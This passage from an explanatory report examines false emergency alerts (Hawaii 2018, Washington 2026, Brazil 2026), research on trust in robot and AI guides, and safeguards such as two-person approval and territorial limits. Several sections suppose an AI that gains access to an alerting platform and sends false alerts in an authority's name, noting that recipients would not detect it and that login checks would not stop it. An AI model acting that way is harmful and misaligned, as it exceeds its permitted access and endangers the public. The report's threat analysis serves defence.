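The same survey included an experiment on the wording of evacuation messages, which is directly relevant to AI because language models are good at persuasive writing. In *Nudging Civilian Evacuation During War*, Martinez, Pompeo and colleagues varied the content of the messages. Some stressed the lives that evacuation would save, and others the risk of death from staying. Some described worsening living conditions, and others the benefit to the army of having civilians out of the way. Half of the messages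 also gave a practical plan with free buses, pick-up points, departure times and a number to call. Each of the 2,006 respondents read one message and rated, from 0 to 10, how well it would persuade people in their city to leave.

None of the persuasive framings scored better than a plain evacuation notice. The practical plan raised ratings by about 5%, according to Pompeo (2025) in *Saving Lives During War*. Zaika had earlier reported a rise from 6.5 to 7.25, or about 12%. The University of St. Gallen's *How to best evacuate civilians during war* (2025), which announced the final published paper, also gives the lower figure, so 5% is safer to use. The plan made the most difference to people who had not evacuated before.

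Participants in the experiment gave opinions about a message and did not have to decide whether to leave. Pompeo illustrates the result with the Donetsk region, where 350,000 civilians remained in Ukrainian-held areas, and calculates that a 5% increase in evacuation would move 17,500 more of them to safety. But a message that people rate 5% higher will not necessarily get 5% more people to leave.

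Offers of transport seem to have mattered more than the wording of any message. People who had received an offer early in the invasion were 12 to 18 percentage points more likely to evacuate, and the association was weaker for people who had received only information. This is a correlation, and volunteers may have offered seats mainly to people who wanted them. But it fits the rest of the survey, in which 82% of respondents saw a real risk of death or injury from missiles and so did not need a better argument for leaving.

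An AI that wrote more persuasively than any official would probably have gained little from it in Ukraine in 2022, because it could not have supplied buses for the people least able to leave on their own. The experiment is weaker evidence about a false alert in a quiet town, where residents would first have to believe that there was any danger. Even there, the alert would probably convince people mainly because it came through the official channel, since they have learned to trust the alert tone and the sender before they read the text. With about 200 readers for each version of the message, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of framing.

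An evacuation order can make many people leave, but the sender has little control over who leaves. Some people leave from places the order didn't cover, and others stay because they are old, have no car or won't abandon a house. An AI with access to alerts could therefore cause a large and disorderly departure much more easily than it could empty a chosen district. Officials also have more time to cancel an order to leave than an order to take shelter. If most people take about an hour to set off, as the Chilean data tentatively suggest, a cancellation sent within 20 minutes would reach many of them before they left.

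## Whether people follow a machine: robot guides in a staged fire

The Ukrainians and Chileans who moved after an alert believed it came from their government. People may be warier of directions that plainly come from a machine. The best-known test of this took place at Georgia Tech about ten years ago and used a robot in a hallway rather than a phone alert. Engineers there hoped to station robots in high-rises to guide people out of fires, and they wanted to know whether anyone would trust the robots enough to follow them.

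### The staged fire

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's true purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It guided some volunteers well, but took others into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice before reaching the right one. For several people it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

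Once a volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and using white arms to point towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the volunteer had entered through.

Everyone followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. "We absolutely didn't expect this," Robinette said. People usually prefer to leave a building by the entrance they know, so the volunteers went against habit as well as the exit signs.

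The researchers also tried versions in which the robot made obvious errors during the emergency. People questioned its directions only in these versions, and even then some followed them towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Across all versions, 95% of participants either followed the robot or stood beside it, which would be about 40 of the 42. Standing beside the robot is not the same as obeying it, but in a real fire it would also keep a person in the smoke.

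### Reasons and doubts

Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they thought nobody would or could have programmed it to mislead people. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure.

The researchers also had doubts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no real danger. Young students may trust technology more than other people do, and some may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. This last possibility is a serious problem because the researchers had told the volunteers that they were testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, and a helpful volunteer who knew that might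 well have followed it anywhere.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether the robot's past failures matter. If politeness was enough to make every volunteer follow the robot, the results would not show a loss of trust in it.

A more convincing experiment would be hard to run. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains that people react as they would in an emergency only if they believe they may be in danger. Researchers have to create that belief without endangering anyone, satisfy an ethics board, and finish within a few days, before word spreads around campus that the fire is fake.

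### Simulations with the opposite result

The same group had found in computer simulations that people quickly stopped using a robot that had performed badly. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017, first submitted in 2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had to find the way out of two virtual mazes that looked like office buildings, and chose before each one whether to use a guide robot.

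In the emergency version, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out of each maze and "survive". About 70% chose the robot as their guide the first time. Of those it guided well, 29 of 30 chose it again, compared with 31 of 60 of those it guided badly.

Another version of the experiment offered 106 people a bonus of up to a dollar for a quick exit. After bad guidance, 42 of 60 chose the robot again, compared with 25 of 30 after good guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted the robot, and many of them chose it out of curiosity.

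*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016) used a simulation much closer to the staged fire. A robot led people to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by a detour. Then a fire alarm sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. Of the people led directly, 71% followed the robot to an unmarked exit, compared with 24% of those led by a detour. Most of those who ignored the robot went to a marked exit nearby.

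Whether the robot regained people's trust depended on when it spoke. An apology or a promise straight after the detour made no significant difference. When, during the emergency, the robot apologized, made a promise or claimed that its exit was closer, people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. The two exits were about equally far away, but participants accepted the claim without checking it. These results cover the 319 people left after the researchers excluded some participants, including those who could not recall the robot's message, so they probably overstate how well such messages work on distracted people.

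The researchers think people deferred to the robot more in the staged fire than in the simulations because smoke and a real alarm made the emergency more realistic than it was on a screen. The bonus version of the maze suggests another explanation. When only a dollar was at stake, most people kept using a robot that had failed them, many without trusting it. The volunteers in the staged fire may have followed the robot for the same reason, if they also thought they had little to lose. The first explanation implies that people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire, while the second implies that many would not. Confusion about the robot's signals is a less likely cause of the difference, because Wagner reports that people understood virtual, filmed and physical robots about equally well.

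### When the crowd goes the other way

People in a real emergency can also see what everyone else is doing. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) added a crowd to an online simulation with 480 participants. Some participants met one robot that led them to an exit, and others met a chain of stationary robots, each pointing to the next. In half of the versions, a group of people ran the opposite way. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

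| How the robot guided people | Earlier mistake | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led them to the exit | No | 75% | 45% |
| Led them to the exit | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Pointed to the next robot | No | 27% | 2% |
| Pointed to the next robot | Yes | 19% | 3% |

The robot's earlier mistake mattered less here than in the 2016 simulation. Without a crowd, it reduced the share of people who followed the robot from 75% to 60%, compared with a fall from 71% to 24% in 2016. In each case, about 64% of people thought the robot had guided them badly, so the detours probably don't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the 2016 simulation had a marked exit nearby, while the later one had no exit in sight. People may give up on an unreliable guide more readily when they can see another way out.

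The crowd had a large effect on whether people followed either kind of robot. A phone alert differs from a robot because it gives everyone nearby the same instruction. If many people act on a false alert early, others will see them leaving and may take that as confirmation, but if most people stay where they are, others have a reason to doubt the alert.

Later physical experiments have not confirmed that nearly everyone follows a robot. Wagner wrote in 2021 that his group's attempts to check its simulations with real robots had produced "mixed results". He also cites another team's trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran a physical evacuation for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), but they used it to predict how evacuees move, and 14 participants are too few for a reliable rate of following.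 *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes further physical tests, in which a smoke alarm sounds and people choose between the robot's unfamiliar exit and the way they came in. The researchers also planned to test how people respond when the robot changes its directions halfway or tells them to shelter in place.

Wagner still thinks the danger is too much trust, and writes in the abstract of his 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. The experiments show that this can happen, but their results range from 12% of participants to all of them, so they cannot show how common it would be in a real fire. Wagner's 2021 design principles recommend that evacuation robots act as authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, so that people obey them. These features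 would also make people more likely to obey a robot that was wrong, which is one reason his first principle is to do no harm.

### Warnings that come from an AI

Recent research has moved from robots to text, which is closer to an emergency alert. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock, 2026) found that between 63% and 70% of respondents at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from language models on subjects including health and public services. These figures are for everyday questions, which leave people plenty of time to check other sources.

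*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* compared government and AI warnings in online experiments with 599 people in China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted them most when both sources agreed. When the warnings conflicted, people tended to follow the one that indicated greater danger, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. An official message that there is no danger might therefore not reassure some people who have seen an AI warning. However, participants responded to scenarios and did not have to leave home.

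People can also follow a chatbot they say they do not trust, as some did with the robot in the dollar-bonus maze. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants used chatbots to carry out cybersecurity tasks. Five people who reported low trust ignored the advice, but four who reported very low trust followed it. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice. The numbers are small and nobody was in danger, but they are a reason not to predict people's behavior from their survey answers about trust.

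### Whether a label makes a difference

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to change what people think of it more than what they do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a representative sample of British adults that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labelled policy messages were just as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

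Stronger warnings have somewhat more effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot designed to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plain AI label did not measurably change their opinion of it. Labels that described its tendency to flatter reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of AI health information made people less willing to follow it. But that study recorded what people said they would do, which may be why its warnings appear to work better.

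In *Building trust in AI during crises*, Cheng reports from surveys in the United States and Britain that trust rose when organisations disclosed that they had used AI, especially when the message mentioned human oversight. This need not contradict the Chinese experiments, in which people compared the AI with the government as a separate source, because Cheng's respondents were judging organisations that used AI as a tool.

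None of these studies put people in danger with a minute to decide, and someone hurrying to a cellar may not read a label. Labels also work only if the sender is honest. An AI that gained access to an alerting platform would send alerts in the name of a county or a government, so recipients would have no reason to apply any doubts they have about machines. They would also be unlikely to recognize the writing as an AI's. Long, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that audiences did not suspect AI involvement in professional-quality public health messages unless someone told them.

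Honest authorities have a stronger reason to use labels, because Long also found that people lost considerable trust in a source when they learned afterwards that it had used AI. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* reports that several working warning systems already use language models for translation. A county that used AI openly, and told residents that an official had checked each message, might keep their trust. But automation bias can weaken the official's check, which would make that assurance less reliable.

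## False alerts sent by authorised staff: Hawaii 2018 and Washington State 2026

A check by an official protects the public only if the official is right about the danger. In Hawaii in 2018 and on the coast of Washington State in 2026, authorised staff sent alerts about disasters that were not happening. The alerts passed authentication and authorisation because the senders were genuine. The two mistakes also give some idea of how people would respond to a false alert from an AI, since people in both places received an official warning when there was no danger.

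### A drill at the change of shift

In 2017, amid tensions with North Korea, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began preparing the public for a missile attack and drilling its staff to warn of one. Each drill began with a pretend call from US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, and ended with a test message that was supposed to go no further than IPAWS, the federal gateway for alerts. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, by the FCC lawyer Wiley (2018), gives a timeline of what went wrong on 13 January 2018.

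The midnight shift completed one drill without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another without notice during the 8:00 a.m. shift change, so that the incoming officers could practise at a difficult time. The two shift supervisors discussed it only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing officers, so was not in the room to oversee it.

At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, the recording departed from the agency's drill script and used the wording of a live missile alert, including "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The other officers understood that it was a drill.

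The officer at the terminal picked the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording for both, and the officer clicked "yes" at 8:07. A minute later the officer's phone sounded the alert tone, the first sign in the room that the warning had gone public.

In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her testimony to a Senate committee, the FCC's McGinnis (2018) said that most broadcasters and all four national phone carriers relayed the alert within seconds. EAS and WEA give them no discretion to question whether an alert is a mistake. Hawaii had about 1.4 million residents and, on an average day, another 200,000 visitors.

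MPR News (2018) reported that the FCC's investigators had found that the officer mistook the drill for a real emergency, whereas early accounts had blamed an accidental click. The officer refused to speak to them, and in January Wiley said they could not fully judge whether the officer had really believed this. By April they had accepted it, writing in their final report that the employee "believed that the missile threat was real" (quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*). A clearer screen helps prevent an accidental click, but it does little to stop someone who thinks a missile is coming and deliberately chooses the live alert.

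### Thirty-eight minutes to a correction

The agency knew about its mistake almost immediately, as Wiley's timeline shows.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel any further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
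| 8:24 | The governor shares the post |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction over EAS and WEA |
| 8:30 | They phone FEMA about which category of message to use |
| 8:31 | A senior official logs in and begins creating the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction over EAS and WEA |

For about 36 of the 38 minutes, the director knew the alert was false. The cancellation at 8:12 was almost useless to the public. It instructed broadcasting and phone equipment to stop repeating the alert, but it did not remove the message from anyone's screen. The agency had to send a second alert to tell people the danger was over.

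Hawaii's emergency management agency had not planned for correcting a false alert. According to the state's review, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), the original system had no false-alert message, so staff had to set one up during the confusion. The agency's missile checklist had no step for telling its press officer, and the governor said he would have posted sooner if he had known his Twitter password. Everyone on the call with FEMA agreed on the message category within 45 seconds, so FEMA was not the obstacle. Staff let 20 minutes pass before they met to discuss a correction, and creating and sending it took another 14.

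Phone lines jammed as people called to ask whether the alert was real. The FCC's final report, summarised in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), found that many 911 calls did not connect and that the state emergency agency's small staff could not keep up with the calls it received. Hawaii's review said that saturated wireless networks had kept key officials from reaching one another, but the FCC found no evidence that congestion had stopped agency staff from coordinating the correction. Staff had access to priority phone services designed for this situation, and none reported using them.

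### Fear and the claim of mass panic

McGinnis testified that the alert had caused "widespread panic", and Hara's review also describes the public as panicked. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the printed record of the April 2018 hearing, includes examples from Representative Colleen Hanabusa. She recalled the image of a father putting his child into a storm drain. She also said that sirens had sounded at Pearl Harbor and that workers there had run and driven off the base. These accounts show how frightened some people were, but not how many acted similarly.

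Disaster researchers usually reserve "panic" for flight in which people stop thinking about whether it will help or whom it will hurt. A father who hides his child underground because the government has warned of a missile is not panicking by that definition, because he is following the alert by using the only shelter he can find.

Research on the public's reaction found much fear but little panic in this sense. *Death Was Not in the Agenda for the Day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019), a survey study, describes people looking for confirmation, contacting their families and trying to shelter, often without knowing where they would be safe. Murthy and colleagues (2019), at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, studied Twitter posts from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people shared the warning, expressed fear and tried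 to find out whether it was true. Complaints about not having known what to do, and distrust of the authorities, appeared mainly afterwards.

Jones and Silver (2019), in *This Is Not a Drill*, measured fear by analysing 1.2 million posts by nearly 15,000 Twitter users in Hawaii. Anxious language rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes while the alert was in force. Users who had seemed least anxious before the alert took the longest to calm down afterwards, at about 41 hours. A prompt correction would therefore have reduced the fear but not prevented all of it.

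These studies can't be used to estimate what share of people across the state obeyed the alert. People who answer a survey about a frightening event may differ from those who don't, and people taking shelter may not have been posting on Twitter. An anxious tweet also doesn't show whether its writer took shelter. The studies are still good evidence against the idea that the whole population panicked.

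Many people may have wanted to obey and not known how. Hara's review found that the agency had begun missile drills before finishing its plan for an attack, that the plan lacked details about sheltering, and that the agency's public campaign had been of limited use. Representative Tulsi Gabbard told the hearing that her constituents were still frustrated by the lack of clear direction. People in Ukraine or Israel know which cellar or reinforced room to use when told to seek shelter, but in Hawaii the order frightened people without sending them anywhere in particular. An AI that sent a false alert would have the same trouble directing people wherever the public had not practised the response.

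### Which error each remedy would have caught

The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the 38-minute delay in correcting it, and made 11 recommendations, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The table shows how the main remedies would address the officer's actual mistake, the mouse slip people first suspected, and the slow correction.

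| Remedy | Officer believes the drill is real | Officer picks the wrong menu item | Slow correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Would have stopped it | Would probably stop it | No help |
| Separate test and live modes | Unlikely to help | Would probably stop it | No help |
| Message preview and a specific prompt | Unlikely to help | Would probably stop it | No help |
| Supervised drills with a fixed script | Would probably have prevented it | No help | No help |
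| Prepared correction, with someone authorised to send it | No help | No help | Would have shortened it |

Two-person approval has the strongest case. McGinnis argued that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert because only the sender thought the threat was real. At the time, only some shifts required two people for a missile alert, and the software could not enforce the rule. The agency responded by requiring two officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. Enforcing this in software also makes a single stolen account less useful to intruders like those who used real accounts in Brazil in June 2026.

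The FCC recommended that the second person check the content of the message, which takes more attention than clicking a second button. If an agency requires two people for every message, it also needs two people to send a correction, because a correction is itself an alert. A false alert will therefore last longer if the second officer has gone home.

Separating test and live modes would probably not have stopped the Hawaii alert, because an officer who believed a missile was coming would have opened the live system on purpose. Hawaii's software was still plainly poor, since it used the same screen and login for both modes. Wiley found that other agencies commonly used a separate login page or application for live alerts, along with colours or watermarks to distinguish them. A federal inspector general wanted to make message previews mandatory, according to AP's *Hawaii's false missile alert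 leads to new recommendations*. That would probably not have helped either, because a preview would have displayed the message the officer meant to send.

Separate test and live modes help with other mistakes. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that an official in Jefferson County, Washington, caused a false tsunami warning in Clallam County in May 2018 while testing a new phone app. A test mode with no connection to the public would have prevented that warning, but not another false tsunami warning the same month. That one began as a correctly labelled test from a federal warning centre. The message was retransmitted in a shortened form without its test code, and the Emergency Alert System treated it as real.

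Changing the drills would have removed the cause of the officer's confusion. The FCC advised agencies to limit who can alter a drill message and to have a supervisor oversee every exercise. It also urged caution about unannounced drills, which Hawaii appeared to run unusually often. These measures require few resources and don't slow down a real warning.

A prepared correction can shorten a false alert. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) said it had added a cancellation command that staff could trigger within seconds. On its own, this would repeat what happened at 8:12, when the alert stopped spreading but nobody told the people who had already seen it. The agency's new correction templates are more useful. A ready-made message might have saved most of the 14 minutes that staff spent creating and sending the correction. To save the 20 minutes before their meeting, the agency would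 have needed a rule about who could send a correction without discussing it first.

The agency also fired the officer, but that alone would have left the next officer with the same menu and prompt, and without a colleague to consult.

### Sirens on the Washington coast

An earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:08 p.m. on Sunday 29 November 2026. Seismologists first put its magnitude at 7.5 and later revised it to 7.4. Six minutes after the earthquake, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a tsunami warning for part of the Pacific coast. The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026) reports that the bulletin did not place Washington in the warning area, but listed the danger to other Pacific coasts of the United States and Canada as still under evaluation.

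Staff at the state's Alert and Warning Center then set off all 121 tsunami sirens along Washington's inner and outer coasts. Under state procedures, they should do this only when Washington itself is under a tsunami warning or a local authority asks for the sirens. A spokesperson, Karina Shagren, said well-meaning staff had "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning", according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026).

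Many people obeyed. In Ilwaco, cars filled the hill where city council member Matt Lessnau lives, and he heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. "You are conditioned that that siren means go," he said. In Ocean Shores, a town of about 8,000, people packed their cars and traffic came to a standstill. In KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026), one resident said friends had seen people driving the wrong way and fighting over places in the queue. That account is second-hand, and nobody has published a count of the people who left. The 911 centre for Grays Harbor County, which includes Ocean Shores, took more than 900 calls in 90 minutes.

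Another Ocean Shores resident turned down his television when he heard the sirens. He thought the warning could not be real, but it kept repeating and he could not make out the words. The standard recording, in English and Spanish, attributes the warning to the National Weather Service and tells people to stay on high ground until they are told to return. The Weather Service had issued no warning for Washington. A real tsunami warning would also have triggered a phone alert, and none came, but few people living by the sea would want to rely on a silent phone as proof that a siren was wrong.

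Washington had no procedure for telling residents that a siren had been activated in error, even though the FCC had urged every agency after the Hawaii alert to write procedures for false alerts. County officials could not quickly correct the error themselves, because nobody had told them the sirens would sound. Clallam County's emergency staff learned of the activation when they heard the sirens. Pacific County's agency later described its search for an explanation in a Facebook post: "There was never a threat, so there was no information to gather."

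Clallam County's sheriff posted an all-clear on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, at 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the federal bulletin and somewhat less after the sirens. The county also sent messages to phones through its own notification service. The sirens did not broadcast either message, so people on a hill who had left their phones at home would have had to hear it from someone else. People were instructed not to return until told to, which makes a missing all-clear especially harmful because the most obedient people wait longest.

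By 7 December the state had made temporary changes to its procedures, but the after-action review it had promised was still under way. Lessnau worried that residents would not trust the next siren. The Israeli earthquake survey suggests that people often forgive an isolated error, but these residents may be less forgiving because the false alert led them to spend part of an evening in their cars.

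### Why a second reader can repeat the first one's mistake

Shagren said Washington already expected at least two duty staff to check a tsunami bulletin together before deciding whether to use the sirens. The review has not yet established whether they did so on 29 November. Either one person read the bulletin alone, and the rule failed because nothing enforced it, or two people read it and still reached the wrong conclusion.

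The chance that two reviewers both make an error is:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

Suppose each reviewer misreads one bulletin in 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misread the same bulletin only once in 400. But if confusing wording causes most of the mistakes, the second reviewer will probably misread the same bulletins as the first. If the second misreads 80% of the bulletins that the first misreads, both will be wrong about one bulletin in 25, and adding the second reviewer will have removed only a fifth of the risk. These hypothetical figures show why the number of approvers matters less than whether they can make different mistakes.

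In Hawaii, requiring a colleague's approval would have prevented the false alert. The officers had all heard the same recording, which included the word "exercise" six times, and only one of them missed it. The Washington bulletin was harder to interpret. It combined a warning for one stretch of coast with a statement that the danger elsewhere had not yet been determined, and a second hurried reader had no extra information with which to correct the first.

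The state had identified both weaknesses before the sirens sounded. The Washington Emergency Management Division's *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis 2026* (2026) examined tsunami warnings across American states and territories and listed Washington as one of three places with critical gaps in training duty officers to choose the right action from a bulletin's technical language. Its high priorities included better training, standard procedures for sirens, and clarifying or removing the phrase "danger still being evaluated". The division also warned that unnecessary evacuations can injure or kill people. After an earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, a genuine tsunami warning reached millions of phones outside the danger zone, and some people who evacuated had car accidents.

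Reading the bulletin together makes the problem worse if one person announces a conclusion and the other looks for words that support it. It would be more useful for the second officer to start from a different source, for example by phoning the National Tsunami Warning Center to ask whether Washington was in the warning area. Extra checks can delay a real warning, as they did in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2025, but a tsunami from Alaska usually leaves time for a short call. A state study of a much larger earthquake, near Kodiak Island, found that several towns on Washington's outer coast would have more than three hours before the first waves.

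As another independent check, software could compare the sirens an officer has selected with the places named in the bulletin. Washington's system lets users activate individual sirens or chosen areas, so it already has the necessary locations. On 29 November, this comparison would have shown that none of the 121 selected sirens was in the warning area. The check would need to allow for a local authority that wanted its sirens on for another reason, but even a prompt stating that no selected siren was under a warning might have made the staff reread the bulletin.

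An AI that summarised a bulletin wrongly could likewise mislead both officers if they read only the summary. At least one of them would need to read the original bulletin, or call the agency that wrote it, before hearing the AI's conclusion.

An alert can reach the wrong people even when the staff approving it make no mistake. On 9 January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, county staff meant to tell residents near the Kenneth Fire, at the western end of the San Fernando Valley, to prepare to evacuate. The warning went to phones across Los Angeles County, which has almost 10 million residents, and a correction followed about 20 minutes later. An investigation by Robert Garcia, a local congressman, found that staff had drawn the right area on the map but that the alerting software had probably failed to pass it to the federal gateway. The message did not say where the fire was, so people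 many miles away could not tell from the text that it was not meant for them. A second official looking at the same map would also have approved the alert. To prevent the error, the software would have had to display the area the gateway had received, or block any county-wide alert that staff had not specifically requested.

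## Stolen logins on a genuine system: Brazil, June 2026

Authorised staff sent the false alerts in Hawaii and Washington. The Brazilian alerts came from authorised accounts, but probably from people who had no permission to use them. Late on Friday 19 June 2026, phones in Rio de Janeiro sounded the alarm that Brazilians associate with floods and landslides. By half past one the next morning, the same alarm had gone off in cities from the Atlantic coast to the western Amazon. Most of the messages contained the word "misanthropy" or a variant spelling, and one announced an alien attack.

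### One platform for the whole country

Brazil's phone warning system, Defesa Civil Alerta, has used cell broadcast since November 2024 and reached every municipality in 2025. TeleSíntese's *Defesa Civil quadruplica alertas por Cell Broadcast em um ano* (2026) describes how an alert is sent. Civil defence officials write the message, set its severity and mark the area. They then send it to ABR Telecom, a telecoms industry association, which directs it to the phone masts in that area.

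Officials send alerts through a national platform called IDAP. State teams send a large share of them, according to Gabriel (2026), in *Defesa Civil aumenta segurança contra hackers e quer novo sistema*. This lets officials near a storm decide whether to send an alert, but it means people all over Brazil have logins to the same platform. Two days after the false alerts, the government had not disclosed how many people could send alerts or what checks they had to pass when logging in.

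### Ten alerts in 102 minutes

Correio Braziliense's *Credenciais do Pará emitiram alerta falso* (2026) gives the times from a document that the national civil defence secretariat sent to the Federal Police. One account sent an alert to Rio de Janeiro at 11:41 p.m. and another to Curitiba, in the south, at 11:45 p.m. About an hour and a half later, between 1:20 and 1:23 a.m., a second account sent the remaining alerts. Officials took the platform offline at 1:30 a.m., according to Moraes's *Entenda ponto a ponto a suposta invasão no sistema nacional* (2026).

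The national civil defence secretary, Wolnei Wolff, counted ten alerts. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, counted at least a dozen, but Wolff's figure fits the secretariat's record better. Nine of the ten went out by cell broadcast and one through an older text-message service that the government had replaced the year before but evidently not switched off. According to all the reports, the alerts carried the "extreme" level, the highest in the system, which sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

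If there were ten alerts, the second account sent eight of them, an hour and a half after the first two had woken people in Rio and Curitiba. Suspending the platform at midnight would have prevented most of the incident. The reason nobody did so is not public. It was late on a Friday, and Moraes (2026) writes in *O que falta esclarecer sobre o envio de alertas falsos* that the authorities were still trying to understand what had happened when they made their first official statements on Saturday morning. In Hawaii, staff knew within two minutes that their alert was false because they had sent it themselves, but when an intruder sends an alert, the authority may learn of it from the public.

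### Where the alerts went

Early reports gave different lists of places, but most of the differences come from describing the same areas in different ways. The ministry responsible for civil defence named eight capitals in a preliminary analysis, reported in Brasil 247's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil alcançou cerca de 30 milhões de pessoas* (2026): Belo Horizonte, Brasília, Campo Grande, Curitiba, Rio Branco, Rio de Janeiro, Salvador and São Paulo. Other reports list six capitals plus parts of Mato Grosso do Sul and the Federal District. Campo Grande is the capital of Mato Grosso do Sul and Brasília is in the Federal District, so both lists cover places in seven states and the Federal District.

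Reports about two places are harder to reconcile. O Popular, a newspaper in the state of Goiás, cites reports of the alert from Aracaju, in the north-east, which is not on the ministry's list. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Brazil’s emergency alert system* includes the northern state of Pará. Moraes reports that no alert went to Pará, which matters because both accounts belonged there. The ministry's list is safer to use, though it was preliminary.

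Nobody has published how many phones received the alerts. Wolff said they had certainly affected millions of people. The figure of 30 million in some headlines is the combined population of the eight capitals, about one Brazilian in seven. Only a survey could improve on that figure, which includes babies, people whose phones were off and anyone outside the area drawn on the map, and leaves out the smaller towns that also received alerts.

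### Two accounts from Pará

On Saturday morning Wolff said he did not believe the alerts had come from an account registered in the system. By Sunday the government had traced them to the accounts of two civil defence agents in Pará. On 26 June, according to Gabriel, the Federal Police did not yet know whether the two agents had sent the alerts or somebody else had used their logins. The government suspected an intrusion.

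The secretariat also told the police there were signs of an agent operating the platform "without the proper territorial restriction". Until then, the government had said that an account could send alerts only to its own state. If Moraes is right that none of the alerts went to Pará, then all ten alerts, from both accounts, broke that rule. By 22 June, the government had not explained how this was possible.

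In the terms used for American counties, the platform authenticated the accounts correctly but failed to limit them to the alerts they were authorised to send. A stolen login should have let an intruder send alerts to only one state. The alerts reached seven other states and the capital because the software either had no limit on where an account could send them or failed to enforce it.

### What would have stopped the alerts

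A digital signature, which shows who issued a message, would not have stopped these alerts. Whoever used the Pará accounts wrote them inside the official platform, which would have signed them as it would any genuine alert. Any mast or phone that checked the signature would have accepted them.

Other safeguards would have done more, though their value depends partly on who used the logins. The police had not established this, so the table covers both possibilities.

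| Safeguard | If outsiders used the accounts | If the agents sent the alerts themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | No effect | No effect |
| Second check at login | Would probably have stopped all ten | No effect |
| Territorial limit enforced by software | Would have stopped all ten | Would have stopped all ten |
| Second approver | Would have stopped all ten, unless the outsiders could also log in as the approver | Would have stopped all ten, unless the approver was involved |
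| One alert per account per hour | Two sent, eight held back | Two sent, eight held back |

Brazil added the second login check within a week of the false alerts. Users must now also log in through gov.br, the government's single login for public services, which sends a code to the registered user's own phone, according to Bahia Notícias' *Governo do Brasil reformula sistema de alertas da Defesa Civil*. Gabriel writes that this measure alone would have prevented the intrusion, which is probably true if the intruder was an outsider with only a password. It would not stop a dishonest employee, or an AI tool that an honest employee allowed to work in the platform after passing the check.

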